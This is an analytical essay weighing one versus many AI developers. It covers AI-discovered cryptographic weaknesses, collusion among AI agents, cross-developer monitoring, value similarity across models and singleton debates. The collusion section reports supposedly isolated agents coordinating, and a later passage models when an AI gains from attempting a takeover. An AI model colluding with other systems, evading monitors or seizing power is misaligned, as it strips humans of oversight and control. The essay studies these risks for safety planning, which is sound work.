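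The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They haven't published their methods, and they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called on organisations to switch "as soon as possible". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used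 families of cryptography.

Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

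Fortunately for defenders, the replacement already existed. Cryptographers had designed the post-quantum standards to withstand future quantum computers, using mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. AI had also helped to test other candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme. No production system was affected, so the discovery did far less harm than it would have after years of use.

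Even with a replacement ready, some secrets are already at risk. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years and an attacker will be able to break the old system in *z* years, there is a problem when

$$x + y > z$$

A medical record that must stay private for 20 years fails this test if attackers catch up within that time, however quickly the hospital switches. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and warns that some equipment people buy today may be impossible to secure in the future (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

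If a less scrupulous developer needs six months to repeat the discovery, it will do so around June 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI finish switching. An organisation that switches its highest-priority systems at Britain's deadline, the end of 2030, would be exposed for another three and a half years. Six months is only a guess based on the usual lag. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how far apart even their discoveries were.

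Two separate discoveries make it likely that a third developer could find the weaknesses too, so secrecy will protect people only for a limited time. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A single leading developer could have kept the weaknesses secret and used them to read other people's messages. When two developers find them, neither can rely on that advantage, because the other may report the problem and prompt everyone to switch. This is a benefit of having more than one leading developer, although nobody outside the two companies knows whether either considered it.

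The case is weaker evidence that 50 developers would behave this well. Both finders are American companies with close ties to one government, and both had their own systems to protect. A foreign intelligence agency, or an American one, might have kept the discovery secret. A few trusted parties also handled the response, and the NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels. Other organisations have to act without knowing exactly what is wrong.

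### Collusion

Many AI systems can't keep a dangerous one in check if most of them join it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against us. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs of an American and a Chinese company cooperate on a joint successor, even though their developers are rivals.

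Secret cooperation is difficult if the systems decide independently. Suppose one system invites 49 others to join a plot, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.9^{49} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. If the 49 are copies that all make the same choice, the chance is 90%.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises METR and Redwood Research's finding that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another. An unreleased model was mainly responsible, and a second OpenAI model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore near-copies, with the same training and similar tasks. An agent has good reason to expect help from its own copy, because it would probably help if their positions were reversed.

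This is a weak test of how rival systems with different values would behave. A system from another company might gain nothing from the plot and might earn its developer's trust, or more computing power, by exposing it. The finding still shows that putting agents in separate computing environments may not stop them from coordinating, so developers can't treat many copies of one system as independent guards.

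Rival systems might agree on aims such as less human oversight or more chips. But if they learn to trust each other by inspecting code or internal workings, people could use similar methods to check the AIs for hidden plans. The AIs would gain an advantage from these methods only if humans couldn't understand or use them.

### Systems that check one another

Having a model from a different developer monitor each AI system can reduce the risk of collusion. If each monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions, three monitors together miss only 0.8% when their errors are independent, while three copies of one monitor may all miss the same 20%.

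Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that each company tested the other's public models for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The exercise is more credible because Anthropic published a result that favoured its competitor. But the companies chose to take part and people directed the tests, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether an AI system would report another on its own.

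*Multipolar AI is Underrated* proposes limiting what each system can do. Under the principle of least authority, every component gets only the access it needs for its task. An AI that schedules hospital appointments could read the calendar but not change prescriptions, and an attacker who took it over would face the same limits. The essay's example is seL4, a small core for operating systems whose designers proved mathematically that it keeps components separate. seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

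This kind of proof covers the software around an AI, and can't show that the AI will use its permitted access well. For example, an AI that legitimately manages a laboratory needs access to dangerous materials. Someone also has to enforce the limits on every developer, including those that don't want them.

The essay also suggests paying rewards for flaws that AI systems find, and requiring the NSA to disclose software flaws it has discovered or bought. Companies would get time to fix the flaws before they are published. More of what is already known about attacks would then be used for defence. But the agency would lose some of its ability to spy, so a government that fears its rivals may refuse.

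Monitoring helps only if someone can act on a warning. A bank can disconnect a faulty trading system in seconds, but nobody has clear authority to switch off a dangerous AI in another country. Byrnes considers fighting dangerous AI systems with friendly ones that would not let people correct them or shut them down. The friendly systems could respond faster than a committee, but if their designers had made a mistake, people could not stop the friendly systems either.

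## Do many developers mean many values?

AI systems are better at checking one another if they differ, and the hope that many values will survive also depends on those differences. Having many developers doesn't guarantee them, because assistants whose owners have different beliefs can still express the same values. Suppose a church, a trade union, a Gulf state and seven private companies each own an AI assistant, and a widower asks all ten for words of comfort. All ten reply that grief takes time and suggest a support group, and none mentions God.

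The church could make its assistant serve more kinds of user by adding a setting that gives believers religious replies. But if all ten owners put their profits into data centres because their rivals do, growth may shape the next century more than the beliefs of owners or users. A world can therefore have many owners, kinds of system or kinds of user without having the many lasting values that the case for diffused development depends on.

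### Will competing systems be alike?

Alignment researchers call a takeoff *homogeneous* if its AI systems are similar and *heterogeneous* if they aren't. Those who expect homogeneity mostly argue from costs. If training a leading model costs $1 billion and adapting an existing one costs $1 million, nearly every organisation will adapt one. A government that distrusts foreign models may train its own, but a failed attempt would be so expensive that it will probably copy a method that has already worked. Developers also use their current systems to build the next ones, so similarities may carry over. By the time cheaper chips let bolder developers try something different, the best systems could be far ahead of theirs.

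If this is right, the systems will probably all be aligned or all be misaligned. The first powerful system would then matter almost as much as it would with a single developer. Misaligned systems might also find it easy to cooperate and wait for the best moment to act, in which case people would get no warning from early failures.

Sceptics of homogeneity expect developers to share algorithms but to use different data in the last stages of training, for example for a medical adviser and a military planner. They think alignment may depend on those stages, so systems with the same algorithms could still differ in alignment. Defenders of homogeneity reply that late training mostly teaches a general system which task to do, without changing its underlying aims. But even identical systems can come into conflict if each is trying to get the same chips for its own owner.

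Fighter aircraft of the Second World War illustrate both positions. Competition pushed rival air forces towards the same solution, so the Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero were all metal monoplanes with one propeller, even though they were used by opposing sides. Similar designs don't imply similar aims, but the comparison is weaker for AI because the training that gives a model its skills also influences its values.

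Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list *monoculture* among the risks of spreading AI widely, meaning that one or a few models become dominant and their subtle flaws turn up everywhere. For example, if five employers screen job applicants with the same model, a good applicant it wrongly rejects is turned down by all five.

### What the measurements show

Models from different developers are very similar in their broad values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each answer expressed one of ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition or benevolence. They counted how often five American and five Chinese models chose each value, and the correlation between every pair of models was 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 Americans who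 answered a sample of the questions, the correlation between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Chance explains part of this contrast. Each person answered about 110 questions, so chance alone would shift each of their ten percentages by about three points, compared with a quarter of a point for a model that answered all 15,000. Two models with the same profile can also disagree on particular questions, for instance if one favours tradition at weddings and the other equally often at funerals. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, so the models resemble the average person but differ less from one another than people do.

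Chinese developers don't seem to produce models with Chinese values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries on two surveys of morals and values. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

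In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want such uniform replies. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in whether they leaned towards religion and tradition or towards reason and social change, or in whether they stressed security or personal autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models wrote their own answers in English, nearly all leaned secular and towards autonomy, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

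These models could express other values when asked. Without special instructions, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values. Varied answers from one model were also better for teaching AI about people's differing preferences than ordinary answers from all 21 models. One developer that tries to serve different people can therefore offer more variety than many developers that don't.

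In the largest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the results with a survey of about 95,000 people. They report that advanced models cluster tightly at the edge of the human range or beyond it. The human type closest to these models values novelty, power and independence, and makes up only 10.5% of the people surveyed.

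The detailed results show more variety than this summary suggests. Of twelve models that the researchers class as closed, nine are closest to that human type, but six of those nine are OpenAI's, so some of the apparent agreement between developers is agreement among one developer's models. Only three of the other six models are closest to that type. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly three times as far from the average person as ByteDance's Doubao 1.5, and two Claude models of the same generation are closest to different human types.

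Research on creative writing is also easy to overinterpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to many models and scored how similar the replies were. Replies from different models had average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82, while unrelated texts score 0.1 to 0.2. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the largest group compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

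But two replies to the same request can score highly for similarity even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original research treats as convergence. Pairs from the original research passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of replies compared time to a river, but many rarer images also appeared, and time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

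Larger differences appear when a model has to choose between two values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from four American developers with over 300,000 requests that force such a choice. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats, so the model must choose between doing as the user asks and being honest about the uncertainty. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency. The researchers selected requests partly because they divided the models, so models would diverge on a smaller share of ordinary requests.

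Models from one developer also disagreed with one another on many of these requests. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), two models gave the same answer to 76.8% of the questions if they came from the same developer, and to 72.2% if they came from different developers. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) likewise reports that opinions tend to correlate more strongly within a family of models than between developers.

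Models differ more visibly on international politics, but not always by nationality. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to the later stages of training, when developers decide how a model should behave. Among older Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over the United States and Japan, while Baichuan 2 favoured it only over Venezuela and Indonesia. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate policies and randomly varied which power supported them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated a policy lower if China or Russia backed it than if a Western power did. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also rated such policies much lower when it had to justify its rating.

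Results from political tests call for similar caution. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites research in which 96.3% of models scored in the libertarian-left quarter of a political map, but argues that a model's apparent bias depends on the test. Overall, current models seem to share broad priorities but differ in how they rank them when two conflict. The shared priorities make it less likely that the models' biases will average out.

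### Does competition preserve differences?

Systems that start out different may become alike. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a future in which minds can copy themselves and hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. Minds that spend time on humour, love and art would lose ground to minds that only work and multiply. Evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent structures until no being was left whose welfare mattered. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

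Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, successors that resemble their predecessors, and traits that make some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions if companies copy whatever succeeds and drop the rest. Hendrycks fears that natural selection will favour systems that deceive people and seek power, even if nobody wants such systems.

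Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose scrupulous companies control 90% of AI resources and grow by 27% a year, while ruthless ones control 10% and grow by 30%. After *t* years, the ratio of scrupulous to ruthless resources is

$$9\left(\frac{1.27}{1.30}\right)^{t}$$

The ruthless companies catch up after about 94 years. If companies replaced their systems every month and the ruthless ones gained the same advantage each time, they would catch up in under eight years.

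The traits that selection favours depend on who is selecting. Dog breeders made dogs gentler than wolves, and customers who reward honest assistants could push AI in a similar direction. This works only for traits customers can observe. If an assistant flatters users so skilfully that they think it is honest, their choices will favour flattery.

A patient AI might compete without changing its values. An AI that loves gardens, for example, could work and invest exactly as a power-seeking rival would, and plant its gardens once it is secure. Selection would then favor neither system, because both behave alike while they compete. AI systems may also keep their values more easily than people do, since they needn't die and can copy themselves exactly.

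But the garden-lover also has to build better successors and make sure that they love gardens too. Suppose that thoroughly checking a new generation reduces its resources by 10% relative to rivals that don't check. After 20 generations, it has 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the resources it would have had without checking. If it skips the checks and each generation has a 5% chance of losing the love of gardens, the chance that the value survives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. On average, gardens get more resources if it doesn't check. If checking reduced its resources by only 2% per generation, it would keep 67% of them, and gardens would get more if it checked. An AI that accepts any powerful successor has an advantage because it never faces this choice.

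No one knows how to find a separate component in today's neural networks that stores their goals. People who expect values to stay stable sometimes imagine that an AI has such a component and keeps it unchanged whenever it improves the rest of itself. Human history also gives some reason to doubt that values will stay stable. The societies that tried hardest to keep everyone's values the same have not usually been the most powerful, and some countries gained lasting influence through colonies that later broke away. The reward for risking a change in values is probably greatest where there are unclaimed resources or untested designs, and smaller in a settled economy.

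Competition can also create variety. Many species of plankton live in the same water and compete for the same light, partly because when one species becomes common, others specialise in exploiting it. Suppose something similar happens with two kinds of AI, so that each grows by 30% a year minus a fifth of its share. At a share of 90%, the common kind grows by 12% and the rare kind by 28%, so the rare one gains ground until each has half.

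Competition might preserve a great variety of AIs but very little that people value. Some people hope it will also produce values we would recognise, since kindness, loyalty and a sense of justice helped our ancestors to cooperate. But people needed these habits partly because they couldn't always tell whether cheating would benefit them. An AI that can tell may cooperate only for as long as it benefits. Even AIs that cared for one another might not care about people.

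### Who will hold the shares?

Christiano considers the opposite possibility, that AI will freeze the distribution of influence. He asks what share of the world's resources serves each set of values, which could be a moral theory or one person's self-interest. If the holders of every set of values reinvest everything and earn the same return, the shares never change. Values served by 1% of the world's resources today would still be served by 1% in the distant future.

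This has not been true in the past, and the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's. Christiano's main explanation is that the most important resource was people, whom nobody could fully control. Parents pass on their values imperfectly. A person who owned 1% of the world's capital would receive only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income goes to workers. Governments tax fortunes, and heirs and managers spend them on their own aims.

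Machines could remove most of these obstacles. If machines do all the work, someone who owns 1% of them receives about 1% of the income from labour as well as from capital. The owner can also design successors and managers that share the owner's values and never retire. Taxation might not spread the wealth either, if the machines gain political rights and vote in proportion to their numbers. Christiano calls this outcome plausible but far from certain.

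Unequal saving would change the shares first. Suppose three funds each earn 50% a year. One wants to settle other galaxies and reinvests everything, a religious order reinvests 80% of its income, and a charity for people alive today reinvests half. Their resources grow by 50%, 40% and 25% a year:

| | Galaxy fund | Religious order | Charity | Effective number of funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.6 |
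| After 10 years | 46% | 35% | 19% | 2.7 |
| After 20 years | 69% | 26% | 4.5% | 1.8 |
| After 50 years | 95% | 4.5% | 0.03% | 1.1 |
| At any time, if all save equally | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.6 |

The last column uses the formula for unequal power given earlier. There are still three funds after 50 years, but one has nearly all the resources. Values about the distant future gain influence relative to those about the present, simply because their holders are willing to wait.

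The charity may still have succeeded, since it has spent half its income every year on the people it wanted to help and after 50 years is about 70,000 times as rich as at the start. Its tiny share matters only for things in limited supply, such as land, votes or other galaxies.

Whether we should expect shares of influence to stay fixed or values to drift depends largely on alignment. If owners can build successors that share their values exactly, shares of influence change only because some owners save more than others. Otherwise, values drift, and selection favors some over others. With exact alignment, many values survive only if people who hold them already have substantial shares when AI takes over most work. Having a thousand developers wouldn't ensure that if a few investors owned most of them.

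### What is a small share worth?

The value of a small share depends partly on what the other owners do with theirs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined *value fragility*, the idea that even slightly different values lead to very different futures when someone pursues them with extreme power. For example, an AI that wants people to report happiness may behave well while its options are limited. If it controlled a galaxy, it might fill that galaxy with tiny machines that report happiness but feel nothing. Value fragility is compatible with people agreeing after long reflection, because it concerns only what happens if differences remain.

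Carlsmith then considers a world shaped by many powerful agents, none of whom has exactly your values. You might expect little good from it, partly because the agents may bargain, agree on a joint plan and act like one agent with mixed values that still aren't yours. They might instead divide the universe and each pursue its own aim in its own part. If one makes paperclips, another staples and a third drawing pins, the result is more varied than paperclips alone but may be no better for you.

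Many people still feel that a balance of power should help, but Carlsmith looks for a strong argument for this and doesn't find one. With more agents, it is more likely that one of them shares your values, but the question is whether a balance of power helps when your values have no power. Rivals might stop one another from pushing anything to extremes, but an agent with limited options still does the most it can with them. Competing agents might also influence one another in healthy ways, as species in an ecosystem do, but it isn't clear why the outcome would be good by your standards. Carlsmith thinks this idea deserves more work and invites others to make the case.

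He also questions whether values are as fragile as the paperclip example suggests. Paperclips are very far from anything people value. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what these mean might do much better, especially if nobody pursues its aims to extremes. If values are fairly robust, people can do well under many AIs whose values are slightly off, and also under just one.

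Fragility could also make AIs more hostile. An AI might find a future run by people as worthless as we would find one full of paperclips, and try to seize power even with a small chance of success. Having many powers weakens this motive. Suppose an AI values ruling alone at 100, a future run by people at 10 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains from trying if its chance of success is above 10%. If it needs four allies and must share the result equally, success is worth only 20 to it, and the chance must be above 50%. If the future run by people is also plural, leaving more room for the AI's aims and so worth 15 to it, the chance must be above 75%.

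The case for many powers is stronger when your values might get a share of the resources. Suppose each developer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of building an AI with your values. With one developer, you have a 0.1% chance of getting everything. With 1,000 equal developers, there is a 63% chance that at least one AI shares your values, usually with about a thousandth of the resources. The average share is 0.1% in both cases. The higher chance of getting some share depends heavily on the systems being different. If all 1,000 developers adapt the same model, the chance falls back to 0.1%.

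Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible has little reason to prefer either arrangement, since a thousandth of the resources supports about a thousandth as many lives. Someone who mainly wants a flourishing Earth should much prefer the 63% chance, because a thousandth of the resources within reach of an advanced civilisation would be more than enough. Someone who wants an end to cruelty everywhere can use a thousandth of the resources to keep one region free of it, but can stop it elsewhere only if the other owners care so little about it that they will give it up for something small in return.

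## Would a single leading actor be safer or more tolerant?

A single leader could forbid cruelty everywhere, which someone who owned a thousandth of the world's resources could not do. It could also stop reckless AI projects and take as long as it liked to test its own systems. Whether everyone else would benefit depends on who the leader is and whether anyone could still correct its mistakes.

### The case for one leader

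A developer without rivals can take the time to finish testing its controls and start again if the tests fail. It has one set of model weights to guard, and fewer people know its secrets. If it is strong enough to inspect every large data centre, it can also stop careless projects without their owners' agreement.

Yudkowsky went further in "Singletons Rule OK", a November 2008 post in his debate with Hanson. He thought a future without a singleton was the "obviously abhorrent" one. If many agents can attack one another, he argued, they all have to spend heavily on defence and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, everyone has to grab resources before somebody else does, which Hanson himself had called burning the cosmic commons. In Yudkowsky's view, the universe then fills with whatever spreads fastest, whether or not it enjoys being alive.

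Yudkowsky also thought that some acts are so terrible that nobody should be able to commit them anywhere. For example, a future computer might hold enormous numbers of captive minds, and freeing them would require someone with the power to stop owners from doing certain things with their own machines.

A commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* suggested that a hundred concerned neighbours could point giant lasers at a torturer's star system. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know about the torture, since it wouldn't change how the system looks from a distance. The commenter answered that a healthy society can check roughly what its members use their resources for. Another participant pointed out that a shared moral code that people defend would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Both sides therefore want a few rules that hold everywhere, but they disagree about whether one body has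 to enforce them.

### Many values under one authority

Yudkowsky favoured "coherent extrapolated volition" over having a singleton impose a political programme. The term roughly means that an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it for longer. He expected well-meaning projects to cooperate more easily on an aim like this than if one stood for libertarianism and another for social democracy.

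He also had a fallback in case AI couldn't improve itself fast enough to take over. Software copies of human minds could set up a constitution that works like a computer's operating system, with a master account controlled by majority vote. Everyone could then live as they liked within the limits the system enforced.

How tolerant this would be depends on the voting rule. With a simple majority, 51% of voters could take away the rights of the other 49%. If changes need 80%, any group with more than a fifth of the votes can protect itself, but a religion with 5% still depends on other people's goodwill. The 80% rule also makes mistakes harder to fix. If 70% of voters come to think that the constitution is unjust, they still can't change it.

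One commenter argued that moral uncertainty is a reason to want a singleton. A singleton can dissolve itself if people change their minds, but nobody can call back colonists who have already spread across the galaxy. This is a good argument for a singleton that is willing to dissolve itself, but the people who most need it to dissolve might be unable to make it do so.

### Why power without rivals is dangerous

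Another commenter cited Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts, and predicted that any singleton would eventually be captured by a tyrant, who could use complete control over matter and AI to prevent freedom from ever returning. This commenter preferred rival powers, even with "lots of incidental casualties", because there would at least be periods when nobody was in charge of everything.

Some arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose a free society has a chance *c* of falling to a tyrant each year, and a tyranny has a chance *r* of collapsing. In the long run, the share of time that people spend under tyranny is

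$$\frac{c}{c+r}$$

Suppose a singleton has a 1% chance each year of being captured by a tyrant, and a tyrant has a 5% chance each year of being overthrown. In the long run, the world would spend one sixth of its time under tyranny. If the tyrant's AI systems suppress every revolt, tyranny is more likely than not within 69 years and eventually certain. A singleton can avoid this only if the risk of capture falls quickly. If the 1% risk halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

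Yudkowsky replied that Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt is about humans, and that an AI needn't share this tendency. He acknowledged that it isn't simple to build such an AI or to trust the people who set it up. His reply therefore helps only once somebody has solved both of these very hard problems.

In a deliberately one-sided essay, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a single dominant AI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. He suggests that most people behave decently partly because they depend on others of similar power, who can object or refuse to cooperate. A ruler who needed nobody would not face this pressure, and the position would also attract people who want power.

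Cotton-Barratt thinks there would be something wrong with having a single ruler, even a kind one, just as it is bad to be a slave with a benevolent master. He also sees something illegitimate in suddenly making every other country and organisation powerless, unlike persuading people or earning money by selling them things. He accepts that a single project might be the best option available, but he would trust the people who chose it more if they recognised the strength of the reasons against it.

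### Believing that the winner takes everything

The day before "Singletons Rule OK", Hanson warned in "Total Tech Wars" that expecting a war over almost any new technology can cause one. If a group believes that its rivals want total victory, it will refuse to share with them and tolerate little dissent among its own members. Its rivals then have good reason to do the same.

Suppose two powers each get 10 if both share their AI technology, and 3 if both try to dominate. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A power does better by sharing if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to try to dominate, and by trying to dominate if it thinks the chance is higher. A few alarming speeches that raise the estimate from 30% to 50% can therefore start a conflict between powers that would both have preferred to share.

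Yudkowsky answered that such prophecies can come true only if sharing would prevent dominance and hoarding would allow it. Beliefs make little difference if the technology develops so smoothly that nobody can win, or in such large jumps that somebody can win even after everyone has shared. He thought that nanotechnology probably fell between these extremes and that AI would come in large jumps. The leading developers of 2026 are only months apart and copy one another constantly, so AI now looks more like the case in between. That makes Hanson's warning more relevant, although a sudden acceleration could still prove Yudkowsky right.

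Hanson said that announcing a plan for your AI to take over the world sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky objected that he hadn't stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket. Hanson replied that stepping on an ant might not seem like war to a human, but a human who announced the plan and underestimated the ant could get badly hurt. Hanson didn't reject every singleton, and said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he came to share Yudkowsky's assumptions.

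Hanson thinks governments are particularly bad at judging these contests. He says they overestimate the advantage of being first and have left a "vast graveyard" of wasteful projects that were meant to help some region win a race.

### One Western project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a more limited step, in which the US government would merge the country's projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or shut down all but the leading one. They ask how this would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

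A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow companies down without a merger. Competition gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. The further ahead the United States is, the longer it can pause without losing its lead, so pooling chips could reduce racing by increasing that lead. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. If a merger cuts the American time by a quarter, to 18 months, the lead grows from 6 months to 12. But if China also centralises in response and cuts its own time by a quarter, the lead falls to 4.5 months, which is shorter than before the merger. China might also try harder to steal the weights or blockade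 Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. And politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training AI systems to be loyal to a few officials. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with. Congress could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but the project would do so only as long as the policy lasted, whereas several separate companies would have to sell their products to survive.

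A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 41%, so a single project is safer if its own risk is below that. But it would be a more valuable target and might face more serious attacks earlier. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects had in total. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to keep the weights from terrorists than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

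They mention innovation only briefly, as one reason a merged project might be slower, but it deserves more attention because safety research needs new ideas too. If each of five teams has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 83%. A single project could match this by running five independent teams, but its managers would have to resist putting all the money into their favourite approach.

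Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power. They had seen no plan with safeguards that a very powerful project couldn't ignore. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

### Objections to their verdict

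One reader of the analysis argued that centralisation would slow AI down enormously, a major benefit for anyone who wants more time for safety. The reader's example was fusion power, where many small projects in the 1960s gave way to one expensive design and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion may have become centralised because it was so difficult. Davidson accepted that slower progress could count in favour of centralising, but he didn't want bureaucracy to delay safety work too.

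A second objection was that the answer depends on how likely AI systems are to take over. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. If the risk is much higher, it matters less which humans hold power and more whether the first project to succeed is careful. A merger could make that project more careful, but it could also put somebody careless in charge, and another reader expected this from the Trump administration.

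Readers also doubted that the government could secure several projects as effectively as one, since a thief can target the least secure. This problem is serious if any stolen model would be dangerous, but smaller if only the leader's best model would be.

Hadshar and Davidson don't think a merger is inevitable, as some people who favour planning one now believe. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could also limit the leader's advantage, for instance by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the fixed-budget model described earlier, this rule would keep buyers within about ten and a half months of the leader. Most followers are already closer than that, so the rule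 would matter only if the leader began to pull away.

### How the kind of leader matters

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if a large intelligence explosion followed the first AGI. The project that built it might become a world government in practice without anyone having planned this. Much would then depend on what sort of organisation it was:

| Leader | How its rule could become permanent | Who might correct it |
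|---|---|---|
| Company | A chief executive or a few owners keep control of the AI | Its government, as long as that is stronger |
| State | Its leader uses AI to stay in office | Voters and courts, or foreign states with some leverage |
| Coalition of states | The largest member ignores the others, or temporary rules never end | Other members |
| AI system | It resists any change to its aims | Nobody, unless it accepts correction |

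A company is the least likely of the first three to end up ruling, because its country's government has an army and can take it over. But if a company did rule, its internal rules would make a poor constitution. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders.

A democratic state has more legitimacy and some experience limiting power. Carl Shulman, whom Hanson quotes in "Total Tech Wars", suggested that a state with a large enough lead could disarm the world's dictatorships and solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. The same lead would let a president who refused to leave office replace disobedient soldiers and officials with AI systems. Other countries might still have some leverage early on, such as the ability to withhold chipmaking equipment.

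Forethought's note therefore favours a coalition of democracies, in which the other members can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It recommends fixed voting shares because digital citizens might multiply quickly. With one vote per person, a country of 5 million whose population doubled every month would outvote the rest of today's world within a year.

The note is less convincing about why the coalition should leave out most of humanity. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone adds only one or two more. By this measure, expanding a ruling committee from one person to ten is worth as much as expanding the electorate from 800 million to 8 billion. The note also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31%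 in the countries most likely to join. That is a better reason for caution about a global vote, although 31% is also a concern.

### A draft treaty

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out such a coalition in detail. The coalition would be modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, which would give the project at least a short monopoly. The project could then slow down or pause during an intelligence explosion without a rival overtaking it.

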